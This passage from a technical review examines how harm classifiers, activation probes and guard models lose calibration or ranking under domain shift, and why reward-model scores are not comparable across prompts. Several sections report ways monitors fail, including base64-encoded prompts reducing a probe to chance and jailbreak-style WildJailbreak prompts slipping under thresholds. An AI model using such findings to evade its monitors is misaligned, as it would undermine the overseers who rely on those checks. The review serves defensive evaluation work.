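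Sadhu and colleagues used a simple activation probe as their detector. It averages the activations of compliant and violating cases separately in one domain, then scores a new case by its position along the line between the two averages. They fitted the line and the threshold on each domain and applied them to each of the other 19, which gives 380 ordered pairs.

| | Same domain | Other domain |
|---|---|---|
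| AUROC, mean | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| False positive rate at a 5% budget | 5% | median 7%, 95th percentile 26% to 31% |
| Accuracy at a threshold midway between the averages, mean | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| Expected calibration error | 2.3% | 15.6% |

The ranking stayed almost intact, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for every pair. The false positive rate at a typical threshold rose only from 5% to 7%, but about one pair in twenty had a rate above 26% to 31%. Mean accuracy at the midway threshold fell by only 2.3 percentage points, but in the worst pairs it was 55.6%, barely better than guessing on data where half of the cases are violations.

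The calibration errors are for scores after Platt scaling, which uses labelled data to fit a logistic curve that converts scores to probabilities. A curve fitted on one domain worked poorly on the others, and the error was at least 40% in the worst 5% of pairs of domains.

Small samples must account for some of this spread. The smallest domain has 16 compliant test cases, so four false alarms there make a rate of 25%. Sadhu and colleagues report the 95th percentile rather than the worst pair, and also check a subset of 210 pairs that small samples affect less. Still, an operator who sets a threshold on a few dozen texts faces the same noise, on top of any real difference between domains.

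The ranking can also fail when the domain changes. Sadhu and colleagues' probes transferred so poorly between regulatory material and safety benchmarks that no threshold could have made them useful. Mean AUROC was 0.55 when they fitted the probe only on regulatory material and tested it on seven safety benchmarks, and 0.48 in the other direction. For questions about finance and law it was about 0.3, which means that violations tended to get safer scores than non-violations.

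### Guards with someone else's threshold

Guard models come with a built-in threshold, usually a probability of 0.5. Sadhu and colleagues ran several guards on the regulatory cases, first with the built-in threshold and then with one chosen on labelled cases from the same domain. Each pair in the table is one compliant case and one violating case.

| Guard | AUROC | F1, as shipped | F1, reset on ten pairs | F1, reset on all available pairs |
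|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
| General language model | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |

These shipped thresholds erred in the opposite direction from those set on Dolly. Qwen3Guard flagged only 0.2% of compliant cases but caught only about 8% of violations. It ranked the cases well, so most of its apparent failure came from a threshold meant for dangerous requests rather than regulatory breaches.

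The gains need a yardstick. Half of the cases are violations, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.67. Qwen3Guard is well above that after the reset and WildGuard slightly above it, while the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 are still below. The general language model, which simply answered a question about each case, was already close to a good threshold. Resetting it on ten pairs made it worse, presumably because ten pairs locate a threshold less accurately than its default did. (How many examples a reliable threshold needs is a separate question.)

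A guard's false positive rate can also vary widely across kinds of harmless text. WildGuard flagged 0.3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca and Dolly, 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and 75.1% of those in the hard part of OR-Bench. Qwen3Guard's rates on the same sets were 0.1%, 5.6% and 56.8%. XSTest and OR-Bench both contain harmless prompts that sound harmful, so the rate can differ greatly even between test sets with the same purpose. OR-Bench is designed to provoke false alarms, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be far lower. But a threshold that rarely flags everyday instructions may still block most requests from a particular group of users, such as people who work in security or toxicology.

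Resetting the threshold also fails when the rule changes. Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every case and refitted their probe, and its AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955. The probe was detecting scenarios that sound like violations. They then tested Latent Policy Guard, which does receive the policy in words. When they replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct, the guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

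No new threshold can fix this kind of concept shift. On a test built so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone revealed the answer, a language model that had to answer with a single word scored an AUROC of 0.507, which is about chance. The same model scored 0.849 on a sample of the cases when it could reason first.

### When the ranking weakens too

In the study by Luo and colleagues, the classifier degrades more in some new domains than in others. Their method measures a language model's attention to three inserted vectors as it processes a prompt. A classifier made of many small decision trees converts those measurements into a score between 0 and 1. They trained the classifier on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails and did not change it afterward.

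The table compares held-out BeaverTails prompts with five altered or new sets. WildJailbreak contains harmless and harmful prompts phrased like attempts to get around safety training. The third column shows ECE after Platt scaling on source data, and the last shows F1 at a threshold chosen on labelled prompts from the new set.

| Prompts | AUROC | ECE | ECE, source map | F1 at 0.5 | F1, new threshold |
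|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English, round trip | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.171 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.065 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.146 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.138 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.123 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

On WildJailbreak, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, while ECE rose eightfold, from 0.045 to 0.366. Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings. But the two changes are in different units and can't be compared directly, and a 0.135 drop in AUROC is itself a serious loss of ranking accuracy. A new threshold raised F1 on WildJailbreak by about 0.1, which is useful, but F1 was still far lower than on BeaverTails.

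When Luo and colleagues reweighted every set so that harmful and harmless prompts counted equally, ECE on WildJailbreak fell to 0.149. Differences in prevalence therefore explain more than half of the calibration error, but a substantial part remains. For the main score, reweighting also removed nearly all of the threshold error, since the best threshold on the source gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak and the best possible threshold gave 0.796. The gap was larger for other scores. One of the six compared had an F1 of 0.420 at the source threshold and 0.725 at the best one.

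The source calibration map improved calibration on four of the five shifted sets in the table and worsened it on the fifth, which contains English prompts translated into another language and back. The score had been overconfident on BeaverTails, so the map roughly halved the log-odds of every score. The scores on the back-translated prompts hardly needed correcting, so the map made them underconfident and raised ECE from 0.041 to 0.171. An operator could not have detected this from AUROC, which was as high on this set as on the source.

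Recalibration can't restore a classifier's ranking once it is lost. Luo and colleagues encoded both harmful and harmless prompts in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits that few people can read. AUROC fell to 0.51, about chance. Recalibrating the scores with an increasing map can't raise it, because such a map keeps the texts in the same order.

Good results on the source data don't show which scorers will still work on shifted data. When Luo and colleagues replaced the decision trees with a logistic regression, it ranked BeaverTails prompts about as well (AUROC near 0.98). Across the shifted sets, its average AUROC was 0.55, compared with 0.75 for the trees.

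They also used the quantile rule to set a threshold from 500 harmless BeaverTails prompts, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The false positive rate on other BeaverTails prompts was 1.2%. On paraphrased and round-trip English prompts, the threshold caught nearly as many harmful prompts as the best threshold with a 1% false positive rate would have. On WildJailbreak, the threshold was much too high. Only 0.2% of harmless prompts exceeded it, and it caught 3% of the harmful ones, while a threshold with a 1% false positive rate on that dataset would have caught 25%.

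### What fails first, and how often?

The clearest evidence that a threshold can fail while AUROC barely changes comes from Shire and Kim, who used the same prompts throughout. The regulatory domains show a similar failure with new text. In the tests on real chatbot traffic, MTK still had an average AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96, but its false positive rate was two to five times the allowed rate.

A change of domain can also make scores worse at separating harmful from harmless inputs. When Luo and colleagues repeated the WildJailbreak test with four other language models, AUROC fell from at least 0.957 in the original domain to between 0.60 and 0.85. An operator who assumes that only the threshold is wrong could reset it, see the right false positive rate, and still have a filter that catches very little.

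How often a threshold fails depends mostly on how much the harmless texts differ between domains. Thresholds set on curated instructions nearly always failed when applied to messages from real users. Between two regulatory domains from the same collection, the error was typically two percentage points but occasionally large. Thresholds also transferred fairly well between ToxicChat and WildChat, which both come from real users, though not exactly in either direction.

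A few successful transfers of a threshold are weak evidence that the next will succeed. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* reports that a transferred threshold met its criterion in three of four configurations but had a 79% false positive rate in the fourth.

The direction of the error is also hard to guess. Real user prompts scored higher than curated instructions and so produced too many false alarms. Fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts reached the threshold, even though they imitate attacks. An operator would have to score harmless texts from the new domain to find out whether the false alarm rate rises or falls.

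### Longer conversations

Traffic can change without any single message looking different. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that people who review alarms usually deal with whole tasks or conversations, while developers measure false positives one text at a time. If a conversation contains *n* harmless messages, each with a false positive rate *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

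$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a filter has a 5% false alarm rate per message and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation is 23% for five messages, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Errors within a conversation are probably correlated, which would lower these figures. In the extreme case where a conversation's messages all trigger the filter or none do, the chance stays at 5%.

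Long inputs may also change the scores themselves, in which case *p* changes along with *n*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes probes for Google's language models, reports that activation probes perform poorly when inputs shift to long contexts or to conversations with several turns.

To set a threshold for the false alarm rate per conversation, an operator can apply the quantile rule to the highest score in each harmless conversation. Gao did this for tool-using agents, taking the highest score among the safe attempts at each task. Thresholds meant for a 10% false alarm rate still gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. Such a threshold also depends on the number of scores per conversation, so it will go out of date if conversations get longer.

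## Can reward scores be compared between prompts?

Most reward models learn from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. This is weaker information than a toxicity classifier's labels, which mean roughly the same thing for every text in its training set. The choices provide no direct evidence on whether a good answer to a coding question is better than a good answer to a medical one. Each prompt is in effect its own small domain, and the same score can mean different things for different prompts.

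### What the training loss leaves free

The usual training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns the results of paired contests into ratings. It assumes that people choose between two options in proportion to their utilities. The reward *r* is the logarithm of the utility. For a prompt *x*, a chosen response *y_c* and a rejected response *y_r*, the model gives

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

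where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The second form follows from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the top. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Now add to every reward a term *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair gain the same amount, so

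$$\big(r(x,y_c) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_r) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

and the loss doesn't change, whatever function *c* is. No amount of data of this kind can determine *c*(*x*), which is called the prompt offset.

Suppose that a reward model gives two answers to a coding prompt 6.0 and 4.5, and two answers to a medical prompt 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5 in both cases, so the model predicts that 82% of people would prefer the first answer in each pair. A filter with a threshold of 3 nevertheless keeps both coding answers and drops both medical ones. Subtracting 4 from all coding scores would leave the loss exactly as it was, and the filter would then drop all four answers. (The 82% may itself be wrong on unfamiliar text, but that is a separate problem.)

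*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with public chatbot leaderboards, which use the same mathematics. On one leaderboard, with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, any chatbot could be compared with any other, so the results determined the difference between any two ratings. Responses to different prompts are usually not compared with each other. As with football teams in separate leagues, the results can rank responses to the same prompt but can't show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

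### Which uses does the offset affect?

| Use of the scores | Does the offset matter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of *n* responses to one prompt | No | Every candidate gains the same amount |
| Group-relative advantages in reinforcement learning | No | The group's mean gains the same amount and is subtracted |
| The optimum of KL-regularised training | No | The offset cancels when probabilities are made to sum to 1 |
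| Comparing two chatbots on the same prompts | No | Both averages gain the same amount |
| Comparing chatbots on different prompts | Yes | The averages contain different offsets |
| Keeping the top 30% of responses across prompts | Yes | Prompts with high offsets take up more places |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Yes | The threshold is stricter where the offset is low |

Group-relative methods such as GRPO sample several responses to a prompt and train on each response's advantage, (*r_i* − *r̄*)/*s*, where *r_i* is its reward and *r̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Adding the same offset to every reward in the group shifts *r_i* and *r̄* equally and doesn't change *s*, so the advantages stay the same.

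KL-regularised training maximises expected reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model π_ref. As Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *InfAlign*, the best possible model has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

An offset multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, *e*^(*c*(*x*)/β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The offset therefore doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can still affect training. For example, if developers clip rewards to a fixed range before training, the offset determines which prompts have the reward differences between their responses erased. Differences in scale don't cancel as additive offsets do. If rewards for one prompt are spread twice as widely as for another, training pulls the model further from the reference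 on the first.

Ranking language models by mean score can be misleading when the models answered different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had five language models each answer one of four mixes of prompts, under twenty random assignments. Depending on the reward model, between 0 and 12 of the twenty rankings differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts.

Balashankar and colleagues had earlier used a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts. They plotted each response's score against its rank among the 100. For most prompts the points lay far from the diagonal, and how far depended on the prompt. They conclude that reward models are typically miscalibrated. But a Bradley-Terry score need not equal a rank, even if all the model's preference probabilities are right. The plot is better read as evidence that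 the same score can be outstanding for one prompt and ordinary for another. Ten prompts and one reward model are too few to show how common this is.

Balashankar and colleagues replace a response's score with the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. This removes any offset or difference in spread between prompts, so 0.9 means the same thing for every prompt. With 100 reference responses, their bound on the error in this share is about 0.14 at 95% confidence. But the share is purely relative, so a filter that accepts everything above 0.9 would keep a tenth of the reference model's responses to every prompt, even when all of them are bad. This doesn't matter for Balashankar and colleagues, who use the shares for training rather than filtering.

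### Selecting data across prompts

Developers often use a reward model to choose which responses from a large pool go into a training set. This is one of the uses that can go wrong if scores aren't comparable between prompts. Standard benchmarks such as RewardBench don't test it, since they only measure whether a model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher score. *Poolwise* tests this selection directly. A scorer ranks all the responses in a pool together, whatever their prompts, and keeps a fixed share from the top, usually 30%. The result is the mean human rating of the responses kept. *Poolwise* reports accuracy on pairs within a prompt separately.

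The main pool comes from HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It has 378 prompts with four responses each, and the scorer keeps 454 of the 1,512 responses. Choosing at random would give a mean rating of 2.83, and choosing the highest-rated responses would give 3.73. For six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the mean rating of the responses each model chose was between 3.20 and 3.33.

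Nearly all of the shortfall comes from comparisons between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated how well each model could do if it kept its own ranking within every prompt but took the ideal number of responses from each prompt. The mean rating would rise by 0.36 to 0.48. Also correcting the rankings within prompts would add at most another 0.055. These gains are somewhat inflated, because only one person rated each response and the ideal selection favors responses that were rated highly by chance.

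#### Training with and without the prompt mean

To find out whether the missing information matters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models that differed only in what they learned about each prompt's average. Their starting point was regression on ratings. For *n* responses to one prompt, with rewards *r_j* and human ratings *h_j*, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\big[(r_j - \bar r) - (h_j - \bar h)\big]^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

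The first part covers only differences between responses to the same prompt. The second ties the prompt's mean reward to its mean rating, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves out. One version of the model was trained on both parts, another on both parts with the mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and a third on the first part alone. All three used the same 5,239 prompts, with five training runs each at two model sizes. The table gives results on 1,123 other prompts from HelpSteer.

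| Model size | Target for the prompt mean | Accuracy within prompts | Mean rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | None | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | None | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both model sizes, the version with no target for the mean was the most accurate within prompts, but it selected worse responses than the version with correct targets in every matched pair of runs. For the larger model, the difference was 0.118 points, with an interval from 0.072 to 0.160. Random selection on these prompts gives 2.850 and selection by the ratings gives 3.808. The larger model closed 39% of that gap with no target and 52% with correct targets. A developer who chose among the three versions by accuracy within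 prompts would have chosen the wrong one, though it was only 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the version with correct targets.

A second experiment used pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, a later collection, and included a standard Bradley-Terry model. The model with correct means beat the Bradley-Terry model by only 0.016 points at picking the best of four responses to one prompt, which could be chance, but by 0.180 points at selecting 30% of the whole pool. The missing prompt mean can't explain all of the larger gap, because the version trained only on rating differences also beat the Bradley-Terry model at this task, by 0.12 points. Training on the size of rating differences evidently helps too, and the Bradley-Terry model's different training settings may also have contributed.

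Better selection may not lead to better chatbots. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one language model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by scores with the prompt's mean subtracted. The two training sets had little in common, yet both models won 50% to 51% of comparisons against the model they started from, and neither judge preferred one to the other.

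### Why removing the offset can do harm

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to remove the offset that the loss leaves free from the scores of the six released reward models, but this made selection on HelpSteer worse for all six. They had two small language models write twelve reference responses to each prompt, then subtracted the average score of these responses from each candidate's score. This doesn't change the ranking of candidates within a prompt.

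| Reward model | Trained on | Selected responses replaced | Mean rating of those dropped | Mean rating of those added | Change in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | pairs | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.333 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1) | pairs | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.264 |
| Tulu 3 | pairs | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.148 |
| URM | ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM | ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.128 |
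| DPA | ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.066 |

The last column is the share of the selection that was replaced times the difference between the two ratings. For Skywork V2, half of the selection changed and the replacements were rated 0.66 points lower, which gives a loss of 0.33.

The same happened with other kinds of quality. On tasks with checkable instructions, such as a word limit, the share of selected responses that complied fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. For news summaries, the share of key facts covered fell for five of the six models, though one of those falls was within the margin of error. The mean human rating of the selected HelpSteer responses fell by 0.10 points with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the scorer and by 0.22 points with Claude Haiku 5.5.

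Three of the six models learned from ratings, so their prompt means should be informative. Surprisingly, the three trained on pairs dropped just as much or more when their prompt means were removed. They may have seen HelpSteer's ratings in some form, although Tulu 3 has no documented exposure to them. The small models give cleaner evidence. One version was trained only on rating differences, so its training loss contained no prompt mean, yet it still dropped 0.159 points when its prompt means were removed.

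An offset can carry information that the loss doesn't require, because a reward model computes every score from the text with the same weights instead of storing a separate constant for each prompt. Suppose, as a simplification, that the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which counts factual errors. From pairs in which one response has more errors than the other, the model learns to subtract, say, 2 points per error. If every response to a difficult prompt contains an error, they all score 2 points lower. Those lower scores are correct, even though no pair compared that prompt with another.

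Other features, such as the length of the prompt, are the same for both responses in every pair. They cancel out of every score difference, so the loss doesn't constrain their weights, and any effect they have on the score is arbitrary. The offset of a real reward model therefore mixes actual differences in quality with arbitrary shifts.

Differences in reward between prompts partly track human ratings and partly reflect features of the prompt, such as its length. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each HelpSteer prompt's responses in two and compared the mean reward of one half with the mean human rating of the other. Across prompts, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31 for the six models. Mean human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the models' mean rewards capture a good part of the consistent differences in human ratings between prompts. On single-turn prompts from HelpSteer2,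 all 17 models tested gave lower scores to responses to the longer half of the prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings hardly differed between longer and shorter prompts.

Subtracting the prompt's mean reward removes real differences in quality between prompts along with arbitrary differences in score. For example, on an easy prompt where every response is excellent, a candidate rated 4 might get a reward of 5.0. If the references also average 5.0, its adjusted score is 0. On a hard prompt, a candidate rated 2 might get a reward of 3.0 while the references average 2.0, for an adjusted score of 1.0. The worse response ranks higher because the adjusted score measures how far a response beats a typical attempt at the same prompt. With the subtraction, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 responses selected from the HelpSteer pool came from the third of prompts with the best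 candidates.

Part of the loss also comes from noise, since a mean of a few scores is only an estimate. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a prompt's other rated responses as the references, the loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points with one reference and 0.14 to 0.21 with three. Extrapolating to an unlimited number gives a loss of 0.10 to 0.17, so better estimates would reduce the loss but probably not remove it.

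For almost every model, subtracting only a fraction of the prompt's mean, to keep the useful part of the offset, didn't help either. When the fraction was chosen on half of the prompts, the best value was zero. Fitting separate weights for the prompt's mean and for the response's distance from it changed the result by no more than 0.02 points in either direction. Raw scores still may not be the best choice for every pool. About a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings is between prompts. In HelpSteer2 almost none is, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores is between prompts. In a pool like HelpSteer2, the offset can explain little of the variation in ratings, so removing it could be harmless or even useful.

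### What happens to an absolute threshold

Keeping the top 30% of a pool at least fixes the share of data kept, but using a fixed score threshold doesn't. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold for each of the six models so that it kept about 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the thresholds kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the models and 32% to 33% for the Llama-based Skywork model.

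A threshold on absolute quality should keep a larger share of a better pool, so a larger share isn't necessarily an error. The responses kept from HelpSteer2 had mean ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, almost the same as the 3.17 to 3.38 for those kept from the original prompts, which were used to set the thresholds. It is more concerning that 3.4% to 8.5% of the responses kept from HelpSteer2 were rated below 2, compared with 0.4% to 3.1% of those kept from the original prompts. At one of DPA's two thresholds, this share rose from 0.4% to 8.0%. The two collections used different raters and rating procedures, so some of this change may come from the ratings rather than the scores.

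### Rewards with an absolute scale

A prompt's offset is no longer arbitrary once the training data include something other than preferences within a prompt. Ratings are the obvious choice, and the experiments with correct prompt means show that they help. But ratings are expensive to collect, and they are comparable between prompts only to the extent that raters use the scale consistently.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a model that expresses quality as a whole number from 1 to 9. It reads the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits and uses their weighted average as the score. Training still relies on pairs. It maximises the probability that a number drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response:

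$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{t<s} p_r(t)$$

A bounded scale doesn't by itself determine the offset. If the model is certain that the chosen response is a 3 and the rejected one a 2, the probability that the chosen response scores higher is 1, just as it is for a 9 and an 8. When the model is unsure, the loss pushes the chosen response's score towards 9 and the rejected one's towards 1, even if both responses are good.

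The remedy is a further step called region flooding tuning, which labels each response good, normal or bad and trains the model to put its probability on scores of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively. The "flooding" widens these regions so that training keeps pushing the scores of the two responses in a pair apart. The labels fix what scores on the scale mean, which pairs can't do. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error was 26.7% for the original 32-billion-parameter language model, 10.6% after training on pairs and 5.2% with the quality labels.

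These figures concern absolute quality, but only at the level of the three tiers, and they come from a single benchmark. In a separate check on 100 excellent and 100 poor responses picked by experts, the labelled model mostly scored the excellent ones 7 or above and the poor ones 3 or below. A scale would be expected to work on such clear-cut cases, but a threshold usually has to separate cases in the middle. With the labels, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy at ranking pairs on RewardBench fell from 91.3% to 88.9%, though it rose slightly on a benchmark of factual correctness. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* suggests that the drop was caused by noise in the labels, which came mainly from an AI system.

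#### Learning from what users say next

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, get absolute labels almost for free by looking at how users react. They took real conversations with chatbots and had a language model sort each user's next message into levels of satisfaction. After discarding the unclear cases they had 186,000 responses on a scale from 1, an explicit rejection, to 4, explicit satisfaction. Their reward model estimates the probability that the label *y* exceeds each of the first three levels, and the score is the expected level:

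$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the whole conversation, including the response. Each label applies to a single response rather than a pair, so adding a constant to one prompt's scores would make the predictions worse.

Peng and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 2.8% for their model and 8.8% for ArmoRM. This is a good result, but it doesn't measure the offset between prompts. They fitted a logistic curve on half of the benchmark, then measured confidence by the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Both scores include the same offset, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

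Another of their tests does address this question. They computed a single AUROC across all the prompts, using 948 responses from conversations held out of training, each with a positive or negative reaction from the user. Their model did clearly better than reward models trained on pairs. However, the test labels came from the same source and labelling procedure as the training labels, which favours their model. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the 8-billion-parameter version on HelpSteer, the responses it selected had a mean rating of 3.24, well inside the range of the other six models.

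User satisfaction also differs from quality in ways that depend on the prompt. People are often annoyed when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even if refusing is right, so an absolute scale built on satisfaction would give its lowest scores to the responses a safety team most wants to keep. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels that reflected users' annoyance at correct refusals. Without that correction, the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter model on prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90% to 29%.

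### Comparing answers to different questions

The other way to determine the offset is to keep the Bradley-Terry loss but have annotators compare responses to different prompts. The difference in rewards between a response to prompt *x*₁ and a response to prompt *x*₂ includes *c*(*x*₁) − *c*(*x*₂), which doesn't cancel as it would if both responses were to the same prompt. Once such comparisons link all the prompts, directly or through other prompts, only a single constant for the whole dataset remains undetermined.

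Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to one prompt, and argue that comparing responses to different prompts can make labels more accurate. Annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality. Two responses from the same chatbot to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, while responses to different prompts also differ because some prompts are easier than others. Sun and colleagues prove, under fairly general assumptions about how quality is distributed, that comparisons across prompts produce at least as many correct labels on average as comparisons within one prompt. In one of their examples, doubling the variance in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 73%. Mixing prompts would double the variance if average quality varied as much between prompts as quality varies among responses to one prompt.

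In experiments with 40,000 simulated comparisons, six language models and two datasets, reward models did better overall when trained on comparisons across prompts. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and mostly disappeared when they were chosen to be as different as possible.

The experiment supports the argument about labelling errors, but it can't show that the scores became comparable between prompts. Sun and colleagues judged each reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses to the same prompt, and the prompt offset doesn't affect that choice. Checking whether the offsets improved would require a test like *Poolwise*.

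The experiment also used simulated annotators. An existing reward model gave each response a hidden score, and the simulated annotators chose between responses using those scores, with some random error. This made every pair of responses equally easy to compare, but the model's own offsets would pass into the labels. Human annotators would have to decide whether a correct tax calculation is better than a decent limerick, and they might decide based on how much they value tax advice and poetry. The learned offset would then reflect which requests they think are worth answering, and a filter with a fixed threshold would remove good responses to the other requests.

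## Do reward models stay calibrated on new tasks and on new models' answers?

Subtracting a reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt cancels any prompt offset, so the difference can still be converted into a probability that people prefer one response to the other. If the reward model is calibrated, people prefer a response in 82% of the comparisons where the model gives it an 82% chance of being preferred.

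The version of ECE that compares confidence with accuracy can miss errors in harm scores, but it works for pairs of responses. A 10% chance that response A beats response B is the same prediction as a 90% chance that B beats A, and the order of the responses is arbitrary. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, counts every pair twice, once in each order.

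The prompts a reward model scores change when people ask for new things, and the responses change when a different language model writes them. The responses change this way whenever a developer uses a reward model to train a better chatbot.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) were apparently the first to measure a reward model's calibration separately under changes to the prompts and changes to the responses. They used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a dataset of human choices between two summaries of the same English text, where the text is the prompt and the summaries are the responses. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

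| Texts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives a mean confidence of 87% on the original data, 81% with translated texts and 86% with translated summaries. Translating the summaries therefore lowered accuracy by nearly seven points but confidence by only about one. Translating the texts lowered confidence more than accuracy, which slightly improved calibration.

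In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the English texts and summaries, at increasing rates. Changing the texts hardly affected calibration, but changing the summaries made calibration worse at first, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. Translation had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words. With more changes, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated on the most scrambled summaries than on intact ones.

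The likely explanation for this odd result is that a reward model has little basis for scoring one summary above the other when both are nearly random strings of words, so its predictions move towards 50%. Its accuracy also moves towards 50%, because the recorded preferences concern the intact summaries and have little bearing on the scrambled ones. The model is then calibrated, but no more usefully than a scorer that gives 0.5 to every text. LeVine and colleagues warn that the labels may not hold for heavily damaged text.

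The stability under new prompts is also only partly reassuring. Even completely random texts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected, although a summary's quality depends on the text it summarises, so the scores must have depended mostly on the wording of the summaries. A score that hardly depends on the prompt will be stable when prompts change, but it will be wrong wherever the better response depends on the prompt.

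LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the two rewards alone, using

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\big)$$

This measure had an AUROC of 0.73 for translated summaries and 0.63 for translated texts. At a true positive rate of 95%, its false positive rate was about 71% in both cases, too high for a practical alarm. The measure also depends on the prompt offset, since adding a constant *c* to both rewards lowers *S* by *c*. The training loss does not determine this constant, so it could trigger or suppress the alarm.

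### More realistic changes

Later evidence supports the finding that new responses do more harm than new prompts. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models on ten realistic changes to prompts or responses. It measured the probability that each model gave to the response people preferred, before and after each change. On chat data, translating the responses lowered this probability significantly for 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it for 20. The most harmful prompt change, adding a meaningless web link after the user's request, lowered it for 13. The models were much less sensitive to these changes on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

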